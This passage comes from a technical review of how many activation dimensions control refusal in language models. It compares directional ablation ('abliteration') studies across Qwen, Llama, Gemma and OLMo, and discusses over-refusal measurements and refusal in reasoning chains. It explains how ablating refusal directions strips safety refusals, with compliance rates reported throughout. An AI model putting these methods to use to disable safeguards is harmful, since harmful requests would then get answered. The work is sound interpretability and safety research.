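Ablating any direction disturbs a model, and the disturbance alone might reduce refusal. Winninger tested this by ablating random directions. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, ablating up to ten random directions did not change refusal rates. But in Qwen 3 1.7B, the compliance rate rose from 0.22 to 0.45, so part of the effect of ablating refusal directions in that model is not specific to those directions.

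Random directions are a weak baseline. In a 4,096-dimensional space, ten random directions account on average for only 10/4096, or 0.24%, of an activation's squared length. Directions along which harmful and harmless prompts differ usually account for more, and removing them disturbs the model more. A stricter test would ablate directions that account for as much of the squared length but come from a contrast unrelated to harm.

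*SafeEvo* (2026) shows that a matched control can have a large effect, although it ablated model components instead of directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating a set of components selected for their role in refusal lowered the refusal rate from 61.0% to 0.6%. Ablating a random set of the same width lowered it to 22.6%, almost two-thirds of the full drop. In a Mistral model, the random ablation raised the refusal rate from 35.9% to 42.1%. *SafeEvo* tested only one random set per model, so it is unclear how typical these results are.

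Two further experiments by Winninger suggest that the kernel classifier's directions differ greatly in their effect on refusal. Ablating only later directions, without the first, removed much less refusal. Adding the later directions to Qwen 3 8B's activations also barely induced refusal. By contrast, the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimized induced refusal in every model they tested and slightly outperformed difference-in-means in most. Their search selected for directions that induce refusal, whereas the kernel classifier was trained only to tell prompts apart.

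### Why failure at *k* shows little

Finding a *k*-dimensional subspace that succeeds gives an upper bound of *k* for the prompts and threshold used. A failure rules out only the subspace tested, so a lower bound would require showing that every *k*-dimensional subspace fails.

Suppose that a model's decision to refuse depends on a single direction **u**, and that harmful prompts have activations along **u**. A method proposes five perpendicular directions whose cosines with **u** are 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Ablating the first *k* of them removes a share of the component along **u** equal to the sum of their squared cosines:

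| Directions ablated | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the component along **u** removed | 49% | 65% | 81% | 90% | 94% |

If the model answers a typical harmful prompt only after 80% of the component along **u** is removed, ablating one or two directions has little effect, but ablating three makes the model comply. If some prompts lie further above the threshold than others, the compliance rate rises gradually as more directions are ablated. Either result would suggest that refusal occupies three or more dimensions, even though ablating **u** alone would end all the refusals.

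The example also matches Winninger's other results. Without the first direction, the remaining four remove only 45% of the component along **u**. Adding the fifth direction raises that component 20% as much as adding **u** at the same strength. The kernel classifier's curve is therefore what we would expect from a single controlling direction that the method located imprecisely, but it is equally compatible with several real directions.

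Joad and colleagues could have made the same mistake with Gemma-2-9B. If they had ablated only the directions from single categories of refusal, and not the direction from a mixture of categories, a single dimension would have looked insufficient.

The intervention itself can also cause failure. Winninger removed the first direction completely but later ones only in proportion to their eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 9 and 1, as in the earlier example, ablation would remove only a ninth of the component along the second direction. His results at *k* = 5 may therefore understate the effect of removing all five directions completely.

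*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) raises another possibility, self-repair, in which later layers sometimes compensate for an ablated component. A model could then keep refusing without having more refusal directions. Young compared older and newer releases from several model families after direction-based edits. The newer release retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than its predecessor, depending on the model family, the method and the search budget. A newer model's resistance to an edit is therefore weak evidence that its refusal has more dimensions.

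### Single directions that work in Qwen 3

Winninger disagrees with Wang and colleagues mostly about models that only one of them tested. Wang and colleagues did not include Qwen 3, and Winninger's single directions suppressed most refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B. Other studies have tested single directions in the two Qwen 3 models where his failed.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, computed a direction for Qwen 3 8B from prompts that the model consistently refused and others that it consistently answered. Both groups came from the same collections of harmful and borderline requests, so the contrast was closer to refusal itself than the usual one between harmful and harmless prompts. Ablating this direction lowered the share of 487 held-out prompts that the model refused from 60.0% to 8.5%, a relative drop of about 86%. Ablating a direction computed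 from the model's written reasoning lowered the share to 7.5%.

The effect was weaker on 24 prompts that all four models in the study always refused without intervention. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), Qwen 3 8B averaged 0.60 after ablation of the first direction and 0.50 after ablation of the second. Ablation also lowered most scores on reasoning tests, typically by 5% to 30% across the four models. So one dimension controls most refusals in Qwen 3 8B, but less cleanly than in older chat models.

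The contrast is sharper in Qwen 3 14B. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating one direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. Winninger's best single direction in the same model reached only 0.06.

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) found that ablating one direction did not reduce a Qwen 3 model's refusals. But they centered the harmful and harmless activations separately before taking the first principal component, which removes the difference between the two averages, so their result gives little reason to think that refusal occupies more than one dimension.

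The most plausible reason for Winninger's weak baselines is how he selected layers. He chose them by how accurately the classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts, while Yamaguchi et al. and Zhao et al. chose the layer where ablation had the greatest effect on refusal. A layer can hold much information about harm and still be a poor place to intervene. Labunets similarly notes that a layer with a high stable rank may have a refusal direction with little effect on behavior, and that the reverse can also occur.

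Winninger's closely matched prompts may have contributed to his results. Petrov's *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) found that, in Qwen 3.5 2B, removing directions computed with topic-matched harmless prompts stopped at most one of ten refusals, while removing those computed with unmatched prompts stopped all ten in several layers. Petrov blames the small size of the matched differences, but standard directional ablation uses only a vector's direction, so its length should not matter. Matching also cannot fully explain Winninger's results, because his difference-in-means direction reached 0.80 in Qwen 3 1.7B with the same pairs.

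His two judges agreed with each other only 84% of the time. They were also stricter than Wang and colleagues, who counted any coherent reply that did not refuse, and he ran the models in a compressed 4-bit format. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between 91% and 6%.

The better-performing single directions therefore weaken Winninger's claim that one direction is ineffective in large reasoning models however it is extracted, though other directions could still make a smaller contribution. Yamaguchi and colleagues found low cosine similarity between directions taken from the end of the prompt and those taken from the written reasoning, and suggest that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models. In Qwen 3 8B, intervening on either direction alone stopped most refusals, but this would also happen if both overlapped with the same controlling direction.

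## How the choice of prompts changes the estimate

Researchers who estimate the dimension of refusal have to choose which harmful requests to use, which harmless ones to compare them with, and whether to match the two sets in topic and wording. Most do not match them. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, compares 450 harmful requests from AdvBench with 450 everyday instructions from Alpaca.

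Yamaguchi and colleagues drew refused and answered prompts from the same collections, which removed much of the difference in source and style, although the refused prompts will still tend to be more harmful. They sampled 25 replies to each of 1,946 prompts and kept a prompt only if at least 80% of the replies were clear refusals or at least 80% were clear answers.

### Topic and style in unmatched sets

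Differences in topic and style between unmatched sets of harmful and harmless prompts can raise or lower the stable rank. Suppose the average harmless activation is at the origin, and harmful prompts shift the activation by 4 along the one axis that controls refusal. Their activations also vary in other ways, with a total variance of 16 spread thinly over many directions. The stable rank of the contrast matrix is then (4² + 16)/4² = 2.

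If the harmful prompts also share a style that the harmless ones lack, every row gains the same extra component. A style shift of 8 along a perpendicular axis lowers the stable rank to (16 + 64 + 16)/(16 + 64) = 1.2. If the extra differences instead vary from prompt to prompt and are spread thinly over many directions, the same added 64 raises the stable rank to 96/16 = 6, even though the model refuses in the same way with or without these differences.

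A shared style also changes the estimated direction. In the second case, difference-in-means returns (4, 8), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with the axis that controls refusal. Ablating this estimated direction moves a typical harmful prompt from (4, 8) to the origin, so it seems to work. But a harmful prompt without the shared style, at (4, 0), keeps 80% of its component along the refusal axis. In a test on such prompts, one direction would wrongly seem insufficient to control refusal.

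Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, measured this problem on WildJailbreak, a public collection of direct requests and requests disguised by role-play or hypothetical framing. In their training data, 95% of the harmful prompts were disguised and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. They computed a difference-in-means direction from these prompts in Gemma-2B and used it to classify new prompts as harmful or harmless. Its accuracy was 94.7% when style and harmfulness were related as in the training data, 69.3% when they were unrelated, and 44.0% when the relationship was reversed.

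These figures imply an accuracy of about 97% on prompts whose style fits their label and about 41% on the others, so the direction tracks style more than harm. Interventions along it still controlled Gemma's replies under all three mixtures, so a direction contaminated by style can still work for an intervention. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, interventions along the difference-in-means direction usually changed which kind of reply was more likely under the original mixture, but not under the reversed one.

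Karlekar and colleagues reduced the problem by fitting one direction shared by both styles and a separate correction for each. In Gemma, the shared direction was still 81.5% accurate under the reversed mixture. In Qwen, its accuracy was only 44.5% to 51.5%, depending on the layer, so separating harm from style after the fact does not always work.

Matching the prompts in advance avoids much of the contamination, but it also shrinks the difference between the groups. Petrov found that topic-matched differences were about a tenth as long as unmatched ones in one model with 2 billion parameters. The reliability formula for difference-in-means implies that a difference one tenth as long needs 100 times as many prompts to be estimated equally well. The actual number needed is probably lower, because matching also cancels some of the variation that the two prompts in a pair share. Even so, a small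 matched set can inflate the estimated number of dimensions by giving a noisy direction.

### Harmful sets that leave out or underweight directions

A narrow set of harmful prompts lowers the estimate. Suppose that refusals of fraud shift activations by 4 along one axis, refusals of violence shift them by 4 along a perpendicular axis, and nothing else varies. A set of only fraud prompts gives a stable rank of 1, and no analysis of that set can reveal the second direction. Adding 5 prompts about violence to 95 about fraud raises the stable rank only to 100/95 = 1.05, while an even split raises it to 2. In this example the stable rank is always 1 divided by the larger group's share of the prompts, so it depends on the balance of the set as much as on the model.

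A threshold can miss a small group of prompts entirely. If a researcher counts the components needed to reach 90% of the total, the count stays at one until prompts about violence make up more than 10% of the set. The estimate is likely to be furthest off when the set leaves out a whole kind of refusal, since Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions cluster by kind.

Most prompt sets leave out refusals of harmless requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, placed harmful, sensitive and ordinary text inside twelve tasks, such as translation and keyword identification, to make 3,725 prompts. They counted it as over-refusal if, for example, a model refused to translate a sentence because of its violent content. For each task, they computed one direction for refusals of harmful requests and one for over-refusals. They then measured how much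 of each set of directions lies along the single axis that fits it best.

| Model | Harmful refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

If these are shares of squared length, the stable rank of the directions in Llama is about 1.3 for harmful refusals and 2.1 for over-refusals. The choice of refused prompts could therefore change the rounded estimate from one dimension to two in Llama, but not in the other two models.

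Sampling noise may account for part of Llama's gap. Only one task produced more than 18 over-refusals, while four produced 56 to 63 harmful refusals each. The over-refusal directions were also shorter. Smaller samples and shorter directions both make the estimates noisier.

Pooling prompts from different tasks also makes the difference between the refused and answered averages partly represent the task. Maskey and colleagues found that refused and answered prompts lay much closer together within a task than in the pooled data. Translation prompts, for example, produced over-refusals far more often than word-shuffling prompts did, so a pooled refused group contains a larger share of translation prompts than a pooled answered group.

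### Matched refusals for knowledge and safety

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Yuri Son and colleagues controlled for topic and wording by writing prompts in groups of four. Two prompts in each group call for refusal, one because the model cannot know the answer and one because answering would be unsafe. The other two are controls, which change as few words as possible to make prompts the model should answer. In one group, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number. The unanswerable prompt asks about a fictional character, the unsafe prompt about a named neighbor, and the controls about the Library of Congress and the management office of the user's building.

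Son and colleagues began with 600 pairs of refusal prompts in 20 subject areas. Automatic filters and a language model judge reduced these to 384, and they found suitable controls for 269 of those. They then kept only the 213 pairs for which all six of their models refused both prompts and answered both controls. The six were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. The filtering ensures that every prompt produces the intended behavior, but it also removes borderline cases, where the two kinds of refusal might differ more.

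The four prompts in a group share a sentence template, which could by itself make their activations similar. To test this, Son and colleagues compared the two refusal prompts with each other and the two controls with each other. In Llama, the average cosine was 0.898 between the refusal prompts and 0.938 between the controls, and the controls were more similar at every layer of every model. This result does not rule out templates as the explanation, because if templates explained all of the similarity between refusals, the controls should be at least as similar. Son and colleagues, however, took it to mean that shared templates do not explain the similarity.

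Subtracting the controls is a better safeguard. For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted each control's activation from that of its refusal prompt and averaged the differences to get a direction. This cancels anything the template adds equally to both activations. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions agreed best, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. It was 0.72 and 0.78 in two newer models, and 0.76 in one of them on a separate set of 125 groups based on XSTest.

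Some of this agreement may still come from how the researchers built the controls. Their instructions favored public institutions and official contacts as replacements on both sides. The knowledge and safety differences could therefore share a component that separates individuals from institutions, whether or not that component affects refusal.

### What two kinds of refusal can show about the total

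Son and colleagues also divided each direction, scaled to length 1, into a common part and a remainder. The common part lies along the line halfway between the two directions and had a length of 0.92 to 0.95. The perpendicular remainder had a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures follow from the cosine *c* and are not separate evidence:

common part = √((1 + *c*)/2)

remainder = √((1 − *c*)/2)

With *c* = 0.70, the lengths are 0.92 and 0.39. With *c* = 0.79, they are 0.95 and 0.32.

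The common part accounts for 85% to 90% of the total squared length, so most of each direction is shared. The participation ratio of two directions is 2/(1 + *c*²), which gives 1.2 to 1.3 here. Neither figure estimates the total number of refusal dimensions, because two directions span at most two dimensions. The direction for a third kind of refusal could add a dimension or lie in the same plane. If the remainder is more than sampling noise and wording, the model's refusal directions have rank two or more. The result does not show that controlling refusal takes more than one direction, because Son and colleagues tested the directions' effect on refusal by adding them, not by ablating them.

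Son and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate one kind of refusal from its controls and tested it on the other kind. A classifier trained on safety refusals worked about as well on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals did much worse on safety refusals. The cosine between two directions cannot explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both orders. The researchers infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component.

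A simpler explanation is that knowledge prompts contain an extra clue, such as an invented name. Suppose both kinds of refusal raise a shared coordinate by 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and knowledge refusals also raise a second coordinate by 2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The cosine between the two average shifts is then 0.71, close to the measured values. The best classifier for knowledge refusals gives most of its weight to the second coordinate because that coordinate is less noisy, but it does not help detect safety refusals.

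| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the example | Accuracy in the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 99.6% | 95–96% |
| Safety | Safety | 84% | 82–86% |
| Safety | Knowledge | 84% | 80–86% |
| Knowledge | Safety | At most 64% | 58–63% |

The example reproduces the pattern even though the shared shift is equally large for both kinds of refusal, and it does so whether or not the model uses the second coordinate to decide anything. The asymmetry is therefore evidence that knowledge prompts have an extra readable feature, but it does not show how many directions control refusal.

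### Repeated openings in refusal training

Besides the prompts in the experiment, the model's training examples may affect the estimate. Labunets proposes that refusal has a low rank partly because so many training refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". The evidence comes from OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Labunets found stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in this model using 60 prompts from each of several safety collections, so the number of prompts did not limit the ranks.

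The argument starts from the first token of a refusal. The model gives each possible token *k* a score, which is the dot product of its final activation with an output vector **w**ₖ. It turns the scores into probabilities *p*ₖ. If the training example begins with token *r*, the training loss for that token is −ln *p*ᵣ, and its gradient with respect to the final activation is

**g** = −**w**ᵣ + (*p*₁**w**₁ + *p*₂**w**₂ + …)

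Moving the activation against the gradient lowers the loss, which means moving it toward **w**ᵣ and away from the average of the output vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes toward the same **w**ᵣ. Training changes the model's parameters rather than changing its activations directly, so the activations follow this push only approximately.

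To measure how repetitive the openings are, Labunets builds a target matrix with one row per training example and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 everywhere else. If *f*ₖ is the share of examples that begin with token *k*, then

stable rank of the target matrix = 1 / (largest *f*ₖ)

This follows because the columns are perpendicular, as no row has a 1 in two columns. Each squared singular value is therefore the squared length of a column, which is the number of examples that begin with that column's token. These numbers sum to *N*, the number of examples, and the largest is *N* times the largest *f*ₖ. Dividing the sum by the largest gives the result.

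For example, suppose 45 of 60 refusals begin with "I", 9 with "Sorry" and 6 with "As". The squared singular values are 45, 9 and 6, so the stable rank is 60/45 = 1.33. The stable rank would be 3 if 20 refusals began with each word, and 1 if all 60 began with "I". The formula is the same as for the mixture of fraud and violence prompts, with opening words in place of topics.

The gradients need not have the same stable rank as the targets, because they also depend on the model's current predictions. Suppose the output vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, and the model is certain that it will begin with some other word, such as "Sure". Every gradient then contains the same push away from "Sure". With *m* equally common openings, the stable rank of the gradients is 2*m*/(*m* + 1), which never reaches 2. For 40 examples divided as evenly as possible, the values are:

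| Number of openings | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of the targets | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Stable rank of the gradients in this case | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

So we should not expect 16 openings to produce 16 refusal dimensions. Labunets checked the gradients, without training the model, by pairing the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals from pools of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings but soon leveled off in the last layer. It was about twice as high in a middle layer, so the limit calculated for the last layer does not apply elsewhere. Since the prompts stayed the same, the rise must have come from the refusal texts.

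The gradients also partly resemble the refusal direction. Small training steps toward refusals moved activations roughly along the difference-in-means direction, and steps toward other replies moved them the opposite way. The gradients' main directions of variation matched less well. In a middle layer, the overlap depended more on which collection the prompts came from than on whether the target reply was a refusal, so much of the variation there probably reflects the prompts rather than refusal training.

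### Selecting prompts with different openings

Labunets then tested whether more varied reply openings are associated with a higher stable rank in the activations. The first experiment used the unchanged model and nine sets of 80 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, all of which the model refused. WildJailbreak includes a reply to each prompt, and Labunets used the first tokens of those replies to build sets with 1 to 16 different openings.

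The stable rank of the activation differences rose with the number of openings. Labunets also computed a difference-in-means direction from each set and ablated it while the model responded to the same set. For sets with a higher stable rank, ablation lowered the refusal rate slightly less and raised the harmfulness of the replies less.

These differences come from the sample of prompts. The model's parameters were the same for all nine sets, so the mechanism behind refusal cannot have gained dimensions between them. The model's own refusals also had far fewer different openings than the collection's replies. A more likely explanation is that prompts whose supplied replies begin differently also differ in topic or style. Choosing varied replies would then select varied prompts, which raise the stable rank. Varied prompts could also weaken the ablation, because a single average direction fits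 each prompt less closely.

Researchers comparing two models need to use the same prompts for both. If one team measured a stable rank of 1.5 on a uniform set of prompts and another measured 2.5 on a varied set, the gap could be due entirely to the difference in prompts.

### Training on different openings

The second experiment changed the model and kept the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 chemistry questions that the model normally answers and fine-tuned five copies of the model to refuse them. The copies learned from refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each about equally common. To compare models that refused about equally often, Labunets used the first saved version of each that refused at least 60% of the questions.

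The stable rank of the activation differences again rose with the number of openings, most clearly in the middle and later layers. Ablating a single direction lowered refusal less in models trained on more varied openings. The largest drop at any point in training was 55 percentage points (22 of the 40 questions) with 8 openings and 37.5 points (15 questions) with 16.

The choice of questions cannot explain this result, because every model learned from the same ones. The result is the best evidence so far that the text of refusal training affects the rank of refusal. The role of the first token is less clear, since the refusals were different phrases and could also differ after that token. Models trained on more openings may also have needed a different number of training steps to reach the same refusal rate.

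The weaker effect of ablation has two plausible explanations. Varied training may have created several routes to refusal, so that removing one leaves the others. Alternatively, a single direction may still control whether the model refuses, while separate directions represent the different opening words of a refusal. The average direction would then mix the two kinds, and ablating it would remove less of the component that controls refusal. Labunets did not ablate several directions together or compare the average with an optimized single direction. Either test would help to distinguish these explanations.

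Stable rank alone does not determine how well ablation works. In OLMo's original training, the supervised fine-tuned version and the versions from later stages had largely similar stable ranks, but ablation lowered refusal considerably more in the later versions. Other changes during training must therefore matter too. Labunets does not claim that varied openings would be a complete defense.

All these experiments used one model with a billion parameters, English text and small sets of prompts. Labunets tested each direction on the same prompts it came from, so the experiments don't show whether the pattern would hold on new prompts. The derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning, while many current chat models also go through preference optimization or other training.

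Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, provide separate evidence that repeated openings matter in a larger model. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the safety requests and the explanations for refusing the same but changing how the replies began. They then tested the models on XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones.

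| Safety replies in training | Compliance with harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|
| Standard refusal statement, then explanation | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then explanation | 55% |
| Explanation only | 71% |

All four models complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Repeating the polite opening, which contains no refusal, caused nearly as many false refusals as the standard statement did, so repetition itself seems to affect what a model learns. Kim and Kim also found that training with the refusal statements made the model more certain of its first token on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that resembled them. They did not measure the dimension of refusal, so whether the models with fewer false refusals also had a higher rank is untested.

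## How the layer and token position change the estimate

A contrast matrix usually holds activations from one layer and one token position, and the same prompts can give a different dimension estimate at another layer or position. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of prompt in 108 matched sets. The forms were already separable at layer 1, but the AUC for predicting refusal along each layer's difference-in-means direction first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55. A dimension count at an early layer of this model would therefore mostly describe the form of the prompts.

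Activations tend to be longer in later layers, so Nguyen and colleagues divide each layer's mean difference by the average length of the activations there. Without this correction, a spectrum calculated from several layers mostly describes the layers with the longest activations.

### Three counts that are easy to confuse

Studies that cover several layers may count any of these:

- the dimensions that refusal has within one layer
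- the distinct refusal directions found across layers
- the directions that a researcher must remove at every layer to stop refusals

These numbers can differ even if the model has only one signal. Suppose activations have two coordinates and harmless prompts always lie at (0, 0). After layer 10, every harmful prompt lies at (4, 0). Layer 11 then adds (−4, 4) to the harmful prompts, which moves them to (0, 4), and the model refuses when the second coordinate exceeds 2 after layer 11.

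Within each layer, the contrast matrix has a stable rank of 1, so refusal has one dimension there. Stacking the rows from both layers gives equal numbers of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which raises the stable rank to 2 because refusal uses a different direction in each layer. Yet removing either axis alone everywhere stops all refusals, because layer 11 has no signal to move without axis 1, and the signal can't reach the place where the model uses it without axis 2.

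The pooled number also depends on scale. If layer 11 made the signal three times as long, at (0, 12), the pooled stable rank would fall to (16 + 144)/144 = 1.11. If layer 11 instead added the new component without erasing the old one, harmful prompts would move to (4, 4). The two layers' directions would then have a cosine of 0.71 and a pooled stable rank of 1.15. Neighboring layers often have similar directions because layers add to the residual stream.

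A researcher could instead join each prompt's two activations into one list, here (4, 0, 0, 4). The matrix of these lists has rank 1, which matches the single signal. But two separate signals that always rose together would also give rank 1, so the researcher would need an intervention to distinguish the two cases.

*Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, a blog post on Llama-3.1-8B, reports results that fit this picture. The post describes removing each layer's own difference-in-means direction at that layer, for all 32 layers. Leaving layer 12 out made no difference, yet removing only layer 12's direction at every layer also worked. The first test used up to 32 distinct vectors but removed only one dimension per layer, and in the second, one vector was enough for the whole model. The post concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.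 The evidence for this is weak because the directions at layers 12 and 13 are probably very similar, in which case removing the direction at layer 13 would erase most of what layer 12 had added.

Comparing directions at one fixed layer can mislead too. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a cosine of about −0.01 between the English and Bashkir refusal directions at layer 30. This suggests two separate dimensions, but the Bashkir direction at that layer may be mostly noise. Harmful and harmless prompts in Bashkir were poorly separated there, and the Bashkir signal peaked later, around layers 35 to 40.

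### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The token position can change what a direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the closing template tokens. The model has seen the entire request at both positions.

Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so the researchers looked at the exceptions, which were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each position, they checked whether these exceptions were closer to the cluster of refused harmful instructions or the cluster of accepted harmless ones. The exceptions grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model refused. Among the neighboring positions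 tested, only the last instruction token consistently showed the harmfulness pattern.

Each position gives its own difference-in-means direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates alone could not show that the directions have different roles.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm. They told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless instruction, such as a request for help making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Only the harmfulness direction, therefore, seems to change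 the model's judgment of the request.

They also ran the test on harmful instructions, for which the normal answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as expected if the model now judged the request harmless. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No", even though that answer wrongly denies the harm. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction directly promotes words with a negative or refusing meaning. In a discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction's effect may be shallower than a decision to decline. The two directions are still distinct, but "refusal direction" may be too strong a name for the one at the end of the prompt.

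Further evidence comes from fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions. This reversed their refusals but barely changed how they represented harmfulness.

Pooling the two positions would make refusal look two-dimensional. The Gram matrix of two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.1 has eigenvalues of 1.1 and 0.9, which gives a stable rank of 1.8 and a participation ratio of 2.0. One dimension would represent the model's judgment of the request and the other its response. Adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals, so the judgment may well feed into the response. If it does, the two directions are successive stages of one process, as in the example with two layers. Neither position has been shown to be exactly one-dimensional, because difference-in-means can return only one vector at each. The harmfulness directions also varied between risk categories, so harmfulness alone may occupy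 several dimensions.

The result of pooling also depends on the layer. *HARC* computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B from the prompt, and another pair from the first 32 tokens of the reply. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were still similar, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. If these relationships were exact, the participation ratio of the four directions would be 1 at layer 12 and 2 at layer 27.

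Published directions often come from different token positions. Joad and colleagues report some of their cosines at the second-to-last token of the prompt. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token in Qwen3-8B but the fifth-to-last in Llama-3.1-8B. Each choice may suit the model, but a difference between two such directions may not reflect a difference in how the models refuse.

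### One direction in Qwen, a poor fit in Llama

The blog post *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs* describes a set of small replications that compared refusal directions layer by layer. They used 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, which a language model wrote to match in everything but intent. The author computed a direction at every layer from the last prompt token, then removed one layer's direction from the whole model while it responded to 100 harmful prompts. A language model scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance, so the percentages below are average scores, not shares of prompts.

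In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the directions from early layers differed, but those from about layer 14 onward were very similar. Removing the best direction gave a compliance score of 91%. *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, a more detailed account by the same author, reports that the average score on general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 0.518 to 0.515. It also reports that pairing the prompts at random changed the results little. One direction describes refusal well in this model, at least for these prompts.

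In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by contrast, only nearby layers had similar refusal directions. Removing the best single direction gave a compliance score of 21%, and removing the subspace spanned by directions from four neighboring layers raised it to 36%. The author concludes that refusal in this model occupies a low-rank subspace.

That conclusion mixes the three counts. The four directions came from four layers, so they could be one signal that changes direction as it passes through the network. Removing all four everywhere takes four dimensions from each layer, even if each layer uses only one. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer alone, as in the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, would test that possibility. A large rise in compliance would show that refusal has one controlling direction per layer. The result also does not show that the right number is four, since the model still refused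 most requests after losing four dimensions.

The token position may also have contributed. Arditi and colleagues searched all the closing template tokens for the best direction, while these replications used only the last one. Another position might have given a more effective direction in Llama.

*Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct* gives another example of a layer that separates prompts well but is not the best place to intervene. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layer 15, by 6.8 standard deviations, but the direction from layer 9, where they were 6.1 apart, had the largest effect on behavior. The author also suspected that the model has a second tier of refusal for extreme requests, and computed new directions from prompts about murder and terrorism. With these, the best compliance score rose only from 21% to 26.5%, which could be chance.

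The post covers seven models, with these best scores for a single direction:

| Model | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% |

Model size does not explain the pattern, because the two smallest models after Llama-3.2-1B are among those with the highest scores. The evidence is limited, though, because one person ran the experiments on models of at most 8 billion parameters, with 100 test prompts and a single automated judge whose scores varied between runs. The gap between 91% and 21% is too large to be noise, but small differences between layers are unreliable.

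### Refusal during written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, which adds hundreds or thousands of possible token positions for the estimate. To study when these models decide whether to refuse, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain agreed more than answers from different chains, so the decision is not fully made when the reasoning begins.

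They then chose 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, cut the chains of thought after each sentence, and let the model continue ten times from every cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. For one prompt, two similar opening sentences led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

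The timing of the refusal decision matters for directions computed by averaging activations over the whole chain of thought. In the distilled model, nearly all of the averaged tokens may come after the decision, while in GPT-OSS-20B the average may combine tokens from before and after it. The same procedure could therefore measure different stages of refusal in the two models.

Refusal can also fade near the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activation at the final token, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, leveled off and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. This drop, which they call the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers, and Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking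 showed little or none of it.

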